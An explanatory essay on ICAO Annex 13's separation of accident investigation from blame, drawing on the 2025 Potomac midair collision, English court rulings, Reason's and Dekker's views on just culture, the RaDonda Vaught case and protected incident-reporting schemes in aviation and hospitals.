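# No-blame safety investigation: ICAO Annex 13 and its lessons for AI incidents

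## How Annex 13 keeps investigation apart from blame

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, maintains it. Its central rule is that investigators study an accident to prevent future ones, and leave decisions about blame to courts, prosecutors and regulators. Proposals for investigating AI incidents often follow this model.

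The treaty itself, the 1944 Chicago Convention, contains little about accident inquiries. Article 26 obliges the state where certain accidents happen to open an inquiry and, as far as its own laws permit, to follow ICAO's procedure, which is set out in Annex 13. ICAO's Council adopted the first edition in April 1951, and the thirteenth, ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), took effect on 28 November 2024.

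Annex 13 contains Standards and Recommended Practices. States must follow a Standard, which ICAO words with "shall", and a state that cannot do so must notify the Council of the difference. States commit only to trying to follow a Recommended Practice, which ICAO words with "should". The ban on apportioning blame is a Standard, but several of the provisions that would give it force in court are Recommended Practices.

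### The rule and its definitions

Under paragraph 3.1, prevention is the "sole objective" of an investigation, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." The rule against apportioning blame would be hard to apply on its own, since an investigator who writes that a pilot's mistake caused a crash has, in ordinary English, blamed the pilot.

ICAO separates cause from blame in its definitions. Causes are the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. Contributing factors are those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. Under both definitions, identifying a cause or factor does not assign fault or determine liability. Safety recommendations, which investigators make to prevent a recurrence, must likewise never have the purpose of creating a presumption of blame. The test for a contributing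 factor is counterfactual, so fog, a confusing chart or a lawful decision can meet it, whereas negligence also requires that somebody breached a duty.

ICAO defines an accident as an occurrence during the operation of an aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft sustains major damage, or the aircraft disappears. An incident is any other occurrence that affects or could affect safety. A serious incident is one in which an accident was highly probable, and ICAO adds that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". Most people would call a serious incident a near miss. Investigators can learn as much about prevention from a near miss as from a crash, even though there is often little to compensate or punish. States must therefore investigate serious incidents involving any aircraft with a maximum mass above 2,250 kg.

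### From notification to recommendation

The state where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. It must notify the states where the aircraft is registered, where it was designed and built, and where its operator is based, without waiting for complete information. It must also guard the wreckage and record any evidence that might disappear. It may delegate the investigation to another state or a regional body.

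Paragraph 3.2 of Annex 13 requires every state to have an accident investigation authority that is independent of its aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020), a set of slides by an ICAO safety officer, gives two reasons for this. The first is credibility, which requires that investigators not write the rules, issue the licences or belong to the industry. The second is that operational staff and companies may withhold evidence if they expect it to lead to proceedings.

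Each notified state may send an accredited representative, and the operator and manufacturer can propose advisers to assist the representative. These participants may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and join the deliberations on causes. In return, they must share what they know, and they may not disclose the findings without the lead state's consent. This arrangement brings in the engineers who know the aircraft best, but it also involves the companies with the most to lose.

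Paragraph 5.4.1, a Standard, requires the safety investigation to be separate from "any judicial or administrative proceedings to apportion blame or liability". Ideally, different experts run the two inquiries. They still have to coordinate, because police and investigators often need the same wreckage. ICAO suggests, for example, that a court official carry a flight recorder to the laboratory so that the court keeps custody of it. Investigators who suspect unlawful interference with the flight must tell the security authorities immediately.

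Annex 13's most detailed protection is for records. Paragraph 5.12 covers cockpit recordings, witness statements, communications between the people operating the aircraft, medical and private information, air traffic control recordings, the investigators' analysis and opinions, and the draft report. The state may not release any of these for purposes other than investigation unless a competent authority, which may be a court, first applies what ICAO calls the balancing test.

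When someone wants a record for legal or disciplinary proceedings, Appendix 2 also requires the authority to be satisfied that the proceedings cannot settle a material fact without the record. The authority then weighs the case for disclosure against the likely harm to this investigation and future ones. It considers, among other things, why the record exists, what the requester wants it for, whether the person concerned consents, whether removing names would be enough, and whether the record reasonably points to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent. The last factor brings "just culture", the policy of punishing only serious misconduct, into the Annex. Disclosure and use may need separate tests, so a judge could let a lawyer read a transcript and still refuse to admit it in evidence.

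Requests for records held by investigators must go to the original source where there is one. For example, the police can still ask an airline for its maintenance file when investigators hold a copy. The protection is strongest for material that would not exist without the investigation, above all what people told the investigators.

At the end of the investigation, the lead state circulates a draft report, normally allowing thirty days for comment, or sixty on request. It must either amend the text to reflect the comments or, if the commenting state prefers, append them. It must publish the final report as soon as possible, within twelve months if it can. If it takes longer, it must issue a progress statement on every anniversary. A state that receives a safety recommendation doesn't have to follow it, but must say within ninety days what it is doing in response or why it will do nothing.

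### How the rule grew

ICAO added these provisions gradually between 1976 and 2016. The fourth edition, applicable from August 1976, introduced an objective for investigations and a privileged status for certain records. ICAO added the requirement to keep blame proceedings separate in November 1994 and strengthened it in 2010. It added the definition of contributing factors in 2013. An independent authority became a Standard only in November 2016, in the same amendment that created Appendix 2. ICAO had set up a task force on protecting safety information after meetings in 2008 and 2010, and its work contributed to those changes.

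The statement of purpose came first, and the institution and evidence rules that support it took another forty years. On 26 November 2026, the Annex began to cover certain remotely piloted aircraft. Amendment 20, which the Council adopted in March 2026, deals with conflicts of interest and becomes applicable in November 2028.

### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the Board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations at a public meeting on 27 January 2026.

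The treatment of the tower controller in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the Board chair's testimony to Congress, illustrates the method. The testimony identified him by his position. He was handling both airplanes and helicopters, work that two people could have divided. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" with ten aircraft on his frequency, and about ninety seconds before the collision he had twelve. About twenty seconds before impact, he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. A microphone key pressed in the helicopter for 0.8 seconds blocked the words "pass behind that".

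The Board was more interested in the conditions the controller worked under than in whether he met the standard of a competent controller, which is what a court would want to know. It found that enough staff were present to split the two positions, and that keeping them combined had increased his workload and reduced his awareness of the traffic. The tower's procedures and training documents had no specific guidance on when a controller should ask for relief.

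FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* quoted the first part of the probable cause, which says the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach. It also cites the agency's "failure to act on recommendations" and an overreliance on pilots keeping apart by eye. The rest of the Board's statement names as further causes the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation, the tower team's loss of situation awareness and failings by the Army. Few readers will take "failure" as a neutral word, even in a document that assigns no fault. Still, it is hard to imagine an office inside the FAA writing that sentence, which is a fair argument for paragraph 3.2. The NTSB also found that existing data showed repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes around the airport, which could have provided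 lessons before the collision.

The Board addressed 33 of its recommendations to the FAA. In September 2026 it judged the response to 11 of them "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). The label can mean that the agency disagreed, offered an inadequate alternative or took too long. One dispute was over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. The Board's chair said it could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The FAA had not agreed to require the equipment. Its administrator said he could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

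Other changes came sooner. *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision* (Funk, 2026) reports that controllers at the airport may no longer rely only on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. PBS News' *Congress poised to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that on 7 December 2026 lawmakers announced a compromise bill that would require aircraft in crowded airspace to carry systems for locating nearby traffic, except on high-security missions. Because the investigating authority cannot punish anyone or order changes, it has to persuade others to act, which has taken most of two years in this case.

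Liability was handled separately from the safety investigation. Relatives sued, and in December 2025, before the Board had voted on its findings, the US government admitted liability in its answer to the first family's lawsuit. It cited a controller's breach of procedure on visual separation and the helicopter pilots' failure to see and avoid the jet. The Army also held its own inquiry. Bash (2026) covered the result that October in *New Army report reveals systemic failures leading to deadly DCA mid-air collision*.

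American law reinforces the separation between investigation and blame. Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a Board accident report in civil suits for damages over the matters it covers. The eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* distinguishes that report, which includes the probable cause, from the investigators' factual reports, which litigants may use. A plaintiff can therefore rely on the facts investigators gathered but must prove causation some other way. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a federal court in Washington State struck out a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it. The statute covers only civil suits for damages, so it does not apply to criminal trials.

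### Courts, prosecutors and unwilling states

Elsewhere the separation is less strict, and critics can fairly object that courts use safety reports to establish blame despite ICAO's intent. The leading case, in England, arose from the May 2011 crash of a vintage Tiger Moth biplane, which killed the passenger, Orlando Rogers, and injured the pilot, Scott Hoyle. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), part of the Department for Transport, reported that the pilot had flown a loop too low to recover from the spin that followed. Rogers's family sued for negligence and relied on the report, which Hoyle asked the courts to exclude.

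In *Rogers & Anor v Hoyle* (2013), the High Court judge, who had seen AAIB reports used as evidence in earlier cases, ruled against Hoyle and held this one admissible. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2014. *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision upholds admissibility of accident investigation reports* (2014), a briefing by the law firm HFW, describes the appeal court's reasoning. HFW had acted for the airlines' association IATA, which intervened on the losing side. The judges treated the report as a mix of expert opinion and statements of fact, to which a trial judge could give whatever weight they deserved. The government and IATA warned that witnesses would become less forthcoming. The court answered that litigants had long based claims on the published reports without apparent damage to the AAIB's work, and that many families could not afford to commission their own evidence.

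Neither side had much evidence beyond its own prediction. The court inferred safety from the absence of visible harm, but this is weak evidence because it is hard to tell when a witness has held something back. Still, the judgment opened up less material than it may seem to. As the Court of Appeal explained in *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers and Another* (2014), the report is public and anonymous, while the records behind it, including witness statements, stay protected. A witness deciding how frankly to talk probably cares more about the statement than about the report.

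Since 2016, ICAO has given states considerable discretion over the use of final reports. Appendix 2 contains only a Recommendation that they consider limiting this use by running a separate inquiry, admitting the facts but not the analysis, or excluding the report altogether. The American rule resembles the second option. A non-binding note to the Recommendation describes using the analysis to assign blame as contrary to the investigation's purpose.

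Criminal cases test how well investigation records are protected. After a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham Airshow in 2015, Sussex Police asked for material that the AAIB held. Clyde & Co's *The disclosure of data arising from accident investigations* reports the High Court's ruling that only it could authorise disclosure. The judges gave the police the cockpit film but refused them the pilot's statements to investigators. That is about what a working balancing test should produce, because only the statements existed as a result of the investigation. ICAO's list of such decisions includes an English judgment quashing the fines that a coroner had imposed on the AAIB's chief inspector. Prosecutors and coroners do press for the records, so keeping investigation separate from blame depends on judges who are willing to refuse them.

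A second objection, harder to answer, is that a state may decline to investigate or may keep the results to itself. After the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin died in the crash of a Brazilian-built jet in Russia in August 2023, Russian investigators told their Brazilian counterparts that they would not, for the moment, open an inquiry under the international rules. The worldwide record was also poor. In October 2020, Desjardin presented an ICAO implementation score of 42.39 percent for keeping safety and judicial inquiries separate while having them cooperate.

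If the state of occurrence neither investigates nor delegates the investigation, ICAO lets the states of registry, operator, design and manufacture ask, in that order, to take over. Thirty days without a reply counts as permission. A similar procedure lets participating states publish safety concerns when a final report fails to appear. Both provisions are Recommendations, and the first gives no right of access to the site or the wreckage. A state can block either procedure by refusing in writing within the thirty days.

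## Just culture and the line between error and misconduct

Even when a safety report blames nobody, employers, regulators and courts must still decide whom to punish, and Annex 13 offers them little help. The usual answer is just culture, which reserves punishment for serious misconduct, but someone has to distinguish that misconduct from an honest mistake.

### Reason's culpability test

Much of the vocabulary comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, whose *Human error* (2000) distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and rule-writers have built into the system, such as thin staffing or an unworkable procedure. They can go unnoticed for years until an active failure exposes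 them. One example is the helicopter route that the FAA had placed close to a runway approach in Washington.

Managers can find latent conditions before an accident only if staff tell them about errors and near misses. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, argued that staff will do this only where they trust the organisation's handling of blame, so a reporting culture depends on a just culture. He called a "no-blame" culture "neither feasible nor desirable", because a few unsafe acts are egregious and colleagues who saw the offenders go unpunished would lose faith in the system. He drew up a decision tree to distinguish those few acts from the rest, to be applied separately to each unsafe act in an accident.

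Drawing the line between error and misconduct starts with intention. Someone who intended both the act and the harm has committed sabotage or something like it, which is probably a matter for the courts. Someone who did not intend the act, such as a person who reached for the wrong switch, has made a slip, which is generally the least blameworthy kind of error. People who intended the act but not the harm fall between these two cases.

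Impairment by alcohol or drugs comes next, which Reason treated as highly culpable unless there was a medical reason. In 1975 the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi misheard an instruction and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the airfield. The aircraft came out of cloud little more than 200 feet above the ground. The co-pilot had been treating himself for a tapeworm with unauthorised medicine that caused drowsiness. Reason called this reprehensible, but less so than recreational drug use.

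The third question is whether the person knowingly broke a safe operating procedure. Doing so may be reckless if the procedure was available, workable, understandable and correct, but if it made the job impossible, the violation points to a fault in the system. A slip is also more culpable if the person was knowingly breaking a rule when it happened, because violations make errors more likely.

Next comes the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone from the same line of work, with similar qualifications and experience, who sees events unfold in the same way. If the replacement would probably have acted the same way, blame only hides defects in the system. If the replacement would have done better, the investigator looks for deficiencies in training, selection or experience. The technician whose miswiring contributed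 to the Clapham Junction rail disaster would fail the substitution test, but he was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so Reason classed his error as system-induced. Without such deficiencies, it would have been classed as possible negligence.

The last question is whether the person has a history of unsafe acts. Reason thought such a history was grounds for retraining the person or suggesting another job, but did not necessarily make the latest error more blameworthy.

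Reason considered sabotage and the dangerous use of drink or drugs wholly unacceptable. He placed possible recklessness and possible negligence in a grey area that required careful judgement. He estimated from "experience", not a count, that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts were blameless.

### The European legal definition

In European aviation law, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines a just culture as one in which people are not punished for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", but in which "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". Like the substitution test, the first phrase compares a person with others of similar background. But the definition gives no method for finding out what those others would have done, and makes no exception for rules that nobody could follow.

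The regulation is more precise about when protection ends. People lose it for wilful misconduct. They also lose it if they show a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and profoundly fail to take care that was evidently required, and their conduct causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Ordinary carelessness does not meet that standard, so some people in Reason's grey area would keep their protection.

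The legal rule is also narrower than Reason's test, which applies to an unsafe act however it comes to light. European Union law protects people who report an occurrence or are mentioned in a report. Their employers may not penalise them on the basis of the report, and states must not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches they learned of only through a report, although national criminal law can override this second protection.

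Countries have found the boundary hard to apply. The European Commission, reviewing the regulation five years after it took effect, noted difficulties with the just culture provisions in particular. A thesis at Lund University, *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), concluded that it was unrealistic to expect a common European understanding of where acceptable behaviour ends.

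### The case of RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017 Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient recovering from a brain injury at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was due to have a scan. A doctor had prescribed the sedative Versed to calm her. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, typed "VE" into a computerised medicine cabinet. When Versed did not come up, she used an override, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*. She took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those that control breathing.

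Versed comes only as a liquid, and vecuronium is a powder. PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* says that Vaught noticed the powder and turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions, but never read the drug's name on the front. She gave the injection and left, and Murphey died the next day.

The hospital fired Vaught within about a week, and she was arrested in February 2019. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, as KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022) reported. She had faced up to eight years in prison. The judge called the death the result of "a terrible, terrible mistake" and gave her three years' probation, according to WHYY's *Tennessee nurse convicted in lethal drug error sentenced to 3 years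 probation*.

The early questions in Reason's test are easy to answer here. Vaught meant to give a sedative, so picking the wrong drug was a slip, and she did not intend the harm. The prosecutor compared her to a drunk driver, but the case against her was not based on drink or drugs.

It is much less clear whether she knowingly broke a safe procedure, and the answer differs for each of her acts. She used the override deliberately, but her lawyer argued that this was normal at the hospital (CBS News, 2022). PSQH notes that the hospital listed this class of drug as high-alert but had no specific precautions for taking it out by override. She told the state nursing board that she had been "complacent" and "distracted" at the cabinet, which sounds more like a lapse than a decision to skip the label. She also chose to leave Murphey. Radiology nurses had declined to give the sedative because they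 thought Murphey would need monitoring, though the hospital's policies did not say how to monitor patients after such an injection.

The substitution test gives different answers depending on its wording. Reason first asked whether a comparable person would *likely* have behaved differently. Most nurses would probably have read the label at some point, so Vaught fails this version. He then suggested asking the person's peers whether they could be *sure* that they would not have done something similar. Many nurses evidently could not, since NPR reported that colleagues feared they might be the next to face prison for a mistake.

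People also disagreed about who counts as a peer. The founder of a large online nursing group told the Daily Herald (2022) that a true jury of Vaught's peers "would have all been ICU nurses". A statement in The Vanderbilt Hustler pointed out that the jury, which included several health professionals, found she had ignored her training.

Her history does not settle much either. The judge noted that she had no criminal record, but she could still have made earlier errors at work, and Reason would have used a history of errors mainly to decide on retraining.

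On these facts, choosing the wrong drug looks largely system-induced. EBSCO's *RaDonda Vaught homicide case* reports that later versions of such cabinets introduced a five-letter search, which suggests that searching by two letters was a latent condition. Not reading the label is harder to excuse and looks like possible negligence. The jury reached roughly the same conclusion, but Reason's grey area gives no basis for deciding whether possible negligence deserves a criminal conviction, the loss of a licence or a period of supervised practice. The European wording, "disregard of an obvious risk", would not have settled the argument either, because a court applying it would still face her lawyer's objection that she could not have recklessly disregarded the warning signs if she believed she had the right drug.

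### Dekker's objection

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher then at Lund University, thought it was a mistake to look for a clearer line. Dekker (2008) argued in *Just culture* that people decide afterwards whether an act was culpable, and that culpability is not a property of the act itself. Each question in Reason's tree requires a further judgement. Calling something a "violation" assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong. Training that one expert considers deficient may be the industry standard to another. Definitions of negligence rely on words such as "reasonable" and "prudent", which somebody has to interpret.

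People make these judgements after they know the outcome. In hindsight it is easy to identify the one procedure that would have prevented the accident, and a check that someone forgot can look like one they refused to make. Dekker describes an anaesthetist who reached into a drawer for a drug to reverse a patient's paralysis and instead picked up the paralysing drug, which came in a vial with the same yellow label and cap. The patient came to no harm, and when the anaesthetist told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake but had not spoken out about it. Vaught's error was worse in some respects, notably the number of warnings she missed, but it is hard to believe that a prosecutor would have charged her if Murphey had recovered.

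The people who judge may also have something to protect. Vanderbilt said that a staff member had "bypassed multiple safety mechanisms", which may be accurate but is also the explanation least damaging to the hospital. In Europe, a state promises not to prosecute people who report unless they were grossly negligent, but its own courts decide what gross negligence means. A nurse or pilot deciding whether to report an error therefore cannot rely on even a clear written policy, because she doesn't know who will interpret it or what outcome they will want.

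This is a strong argument against relying on a good definition alone, but a weaker one against drawing lines at all. Some judgements are better than others even though people construct them, and few would hesitate to call flying drunk misconduct. Dekker accepts that such judgements are possible. He advises settling in advance who will make them, bringing in colleagues who know the work, and keeping the person's direct manager from being the first to handle the case. He also considers having judges screen prosecutions and having disciplinary boards within a profession, though he warns that a board may sacrifice an individual to protect the profession's reputation. Reason had also suggested a "jury" of peers for the substitution test, so he and Dekker are closer in practice than in theory.

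In the third edition of *Just Culture*, Dekker describes the usual approach as retributive. It starts from which rule was broken, who broke it and what the consequences should be. His restorative alternative starts from who is hurt, what they need and whose obligation it is to meet that need.

The Vaught case hurt Murphey's family first of all, but also the nurse and her colleagues. The family might need an honest explanation, compensation and some assurance that the hospital has changed. Most of those obligations fall on the hospital. Vaught's would be to explain what she did and help prevent a repeat. The trial made that harder. She did not testify, and prosecutors played the jury a recording of her admitting the error. The American Nurses Association's *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught* objected to "criminalizing the honest reporting of mistakes". Vaught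 has since given her account in talks about hospital safety. Garvey, a supporter of the talks, said in an interview for *She made a fatal medical mistake* (Farmer, 2026) that defendants' lawyers usually tell them to keep quiet. He also thought the nursing board should have acted immediately, but it revoked her licence only after the case had become a criminal matter.

A restorative process needs willing participants, and its value is much less clear when a practitioner admits nothing and continues to endanger patients.

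### The case for more accountability

In *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (2009), Wachter and Pronovost, two leaders of the patient safety movement, thought hospitals had become too forgiving. Their main example was hand washing. Wachter wrote in *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (The Health Care Blog, 2009) that compliance at most hospitals was between 30 and 70 percent, even where there were gel dispensers every two feet. He wrote that his hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his discharge paperwork, but that he could go five years without washing his hands and face no consequences. An airline captain had told him that a pilot who refused to run a checklist would be fired.

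The two doctors' urgency came from an estimate, reported in Claims Journal (2009), that infections acquired during treatment kill about 100,000 people a year in the United States. They proposed penalties for repeated failures to follow established safety rules, mostly suspensions of the right to treat patients. They accepted that "no blame" suits most errors, but regarded it as a tool rather than a moral principle, and said patients do not see it as a moral principle either. They also argued that a profession that will not discipline its own members invites regulators to do so.

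Reason's framework can account for most of this. He wrote that front-line staff know who the habitual rule-benders are, and that dismissing them protects their colleagues. A doctor who walks past a hand-sanitiser dispenser is ignoring a rule that is available, workable and correct, which makes the violation possibly reckless. Half his peers do the same, but that doesn't excuse him, because Reason applied the substitution test, which asks whether peers would have acted the same way, only after settling whether the non-compliance was deliberate. But Reason also recognised that some shortcuts become so routine that people take them without deciding to. If skipping the dispenser has become automatic, a warning and closer supervision make more sense as a first response than suspension. He also thought that slow punishment generally fails to improve behaviour and breeds resentment, and Vaught's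 conviction came more than four years after her error.

Dekker replies that a system without blame still holds people to account by having them explain what happened and help put it right, and that people explain less when they fear punishment. For hand washing, that would mean finding out from doctors why they don't do it and making someone responsible for the changes. This is sensible advice for a hospital that has never asked. It does not cover the doctor who has been asked, has no good answer and still refuses to wash his hands, and Wachter and Pronovost have the stronger argument in that case.

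The positions are harder to rank by how well they serve victims. Restorative questions give families a larger role than a disciplinary hearing does, but some families may want punishment. Dekker told Wachter in an interview for PSNet that what seems just to one person can seem deeply unjust to another. He also acknowledges that rules that protect people who report, by keeping incident reports from prosecutors, can keep those reports from patients and their relatives too.

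## How protected reporting works and what it has achieved

Reason and Dekker disagreed about how to separate error from misconduct, but both expected people to report less when they fear punishment. Protected reporting is meant to remove that fear by giving reporters confidentiality, limited immunity from penalties, or both. Aviation has used it for half a century, and hospitals have tried to copy it.

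### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 approaching Dulles airport near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A controller cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, which was too low for the terrain ahead. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines. The pilots' association AOPA, in *NASA ASRS Reports*, traces the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this failure to share information.

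The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Because the FAA also licensed and penalised the people it wanted to hear from, they had good reason to keep quiet. That August it agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports instead. NASA does aviation research but cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence. The current circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), explains that using a third party was meant to guarantee anonymity and so increase the flow of information. The NASA-run Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating in April 1976 and has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the flight-training site Boldmethod.

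Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA staff first check reports for crimes and accidents. They refer crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.

With any other report, staff can use the strip to contact the reporter if something is unclear. They then time-stamp the strip and send it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy. They also delete anything that could identify the reporter or anyone else in the report. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA after removing the names. The FAA stated in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

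Reporters get two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to take enforcement action against them. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar data or a complaint, the reporter can produce the stamped strip and avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA may still formally find that a violation occurred. The circular does not promise protection from having a licence revoked.

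This waiver of the penalty has four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person lacks the qualifications or competence to hold a licence.
- The FAA has not found the person to have committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The person filed within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

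Air traffic controllers have a separate programme, so the waiver does not apply to them. For everyone else, failing a condition does not always mean losing confidentiality as well:

| What the person reports | Can the FAA use the report? | Does the FAA waive the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent violation, within ten days | No | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
| Inadvertent violation, after the deadline | No | No |
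| Deliberate violation that is not a crime | No | No |
| Accident or crime | Yes | No |

These conditions are easier to apply than Reason's culpability test, but they make protection depend partly on luck. A pilot who misreads a chart can get the waiver after narrowly missing a hill, but not after hitting it. After an accident, a pilot has to rely on the less certain protection that Annex 13 gives to witness statements.

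### Denmark's 2001 law

Before Denmark's 2001 reform, the authorities could release pilots' reports to the press on request, and prosecutors could use them. In 2000 the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association went on national television to describe the obstacles to reporting, and a parliamentary subcommittee took up the matter.

The resulting law took effect in August 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that people who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Employers may still retrain a reporter or remove them from duty for safety reasons, but not as a punishment. The law also made it an offence to breach a reporter's confidentiality or to fail to report.

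Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an ICAO conference, gave the reporting system's results after two years. Reports of operational occurrences had risen by more than 75 percent, and the aviation authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Many described situations that could have led to a runway incursion (an aircraft or vehicle on a runway when it should not be), and the authority and service providers acted on them.

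The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) reports a much larger increase in Danish air traffic control, from 15 reports the year before the new rules to 980 in their first year. These totals exaggerate the change, because the new rules also required controllers to report technical faults and departures from procedure, which they had seldom reported before. Reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, give a fairer comparison. They rose from 15 to between 40 and 50.

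Even that increase may not be due to protection alone, since reporting became compulsory at the same time. The air traffic control company also briefed its controllers, introduced electronic reporting and set up a new investigation department. The Danish figures show that the whole package produced more reports, but not how much of the increase came from immunity rather than the threatened fine.

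Events in the Netherlands suggest that fear of punishment does affect reporting. In 2000, Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 runway incursion at Amsterdam. FlightGlobal cited the Dutch air traffic control agency's account of incident reporting afterwards as evidence that punishment discourages staff from reporting. The Dutch case involved no new reporting duty that could confound this evidence, but the evidence comes from the controllers' employer.

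### How much goes unreported

A scheme can receive thousands of reports and still miss most events. To measure its coverage, researchers need to estimate how many events occurred, including those nobody reported.

Richard Dolbeer, a wildlife specialist who has worked on the FAA's database of collisions between aircraft and animals, estimated in 2015 that 91 percent of strikes on commercial aircraft were reported at US airports certificated for passenger service. For civil aviation as a whole, the figure for 2009 to 2013 was 47 percent, according to AINonline (2015). Dolbeer concluded that the voluntary system already produced enough reports to track national trends, and that reporting did not need to be mandatory.

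Incident reporting has worked far less well in hospitals. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), examined cases of harm that inspectors had already identified in a nationally representative sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. The inspectors asked the hospitals for any incident reports on those cases. All 189 hospitals surveyed had a reporting system, but the systems had captured only an estimated 14 percent of the harm.

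The contrast is not a test of no-blame rules, because the two kinds of event differ in other ways. A pilot who hits a gull has usually done nothing wrong and often has a mark on the aircraft as evidence. Harm to a patient may look like a complication of the illness, and reporting it may cast doubt on a colleague's work.

Hospital administrators also mainly cited a reason other than fear: staff had not seen about 61 percent of all the harm events as reportable. Another 25 percent, they said, were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Administrators may underestimate how frightened their staff are, but immunity would do little for staff who don't realise there is anything to report.

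The HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, returned to the question using patients discharged in October 2018. It again attributed many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals missed 49 percent of 266 harm events and captured 94, about 35 percent. The inspectors could not tell what had happened with the rest. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm.

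The later study also counted events that hospitals had found by means other than staff reports, mostly reviews of medical records and real-time monitoring, so the rise from 14 to 35 percent does not reflect staff reporting alone. The result is still useful because these methods do not depend on anyone's willingness to confess.

### Just culture programmes in hospitals

Hospitals adopted just culture in the hope that staff would speak up and patients would be safer. Edwards (2018) looked for both effects in US hospitals in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*. He surveyed 457 hospitals about how they review doctors' work, received 270 responses, and compared the answers with public quality ratings and a federal survey of hospital staff.

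Of the hospitals that responded, 211 (79 percent) had adopted just culture, and more than half of respondents believed it had helped. But Physician's Weekly (2018) quotes Edwards as finding no correlation with published safety measures beyond what chance would produce. The 33 hospitals that rated the impact as strongly positive did have a somewhat better process for reviewing doctors' work, but people who run a good process may be more inclined to praise it.

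Staff attitudes had barely changed either. In an early round of the federal survey, covering 382 hospitals, an average of 43 percent of staff answers about their hospital's response to error were positive, the lowest score of the twelve areas. Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having "Just Cultures"?* (2018), written by a management consultant, put the figure at 47 percent by 2018. It also questioned what "adopted" meant in these hospitals, since an executive's signature on a policy does not change a hospital's culture.

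That question limits what Edwards's study can show. The study relied on hospitals' descriptions of themselves and compared them at one point in time. A programme that managers had announced but never carried out would count the same as one that had changed how managers treat staff. The study is good evidence that adopting the label achieves little, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a hospital stops punishing honest mistakes.

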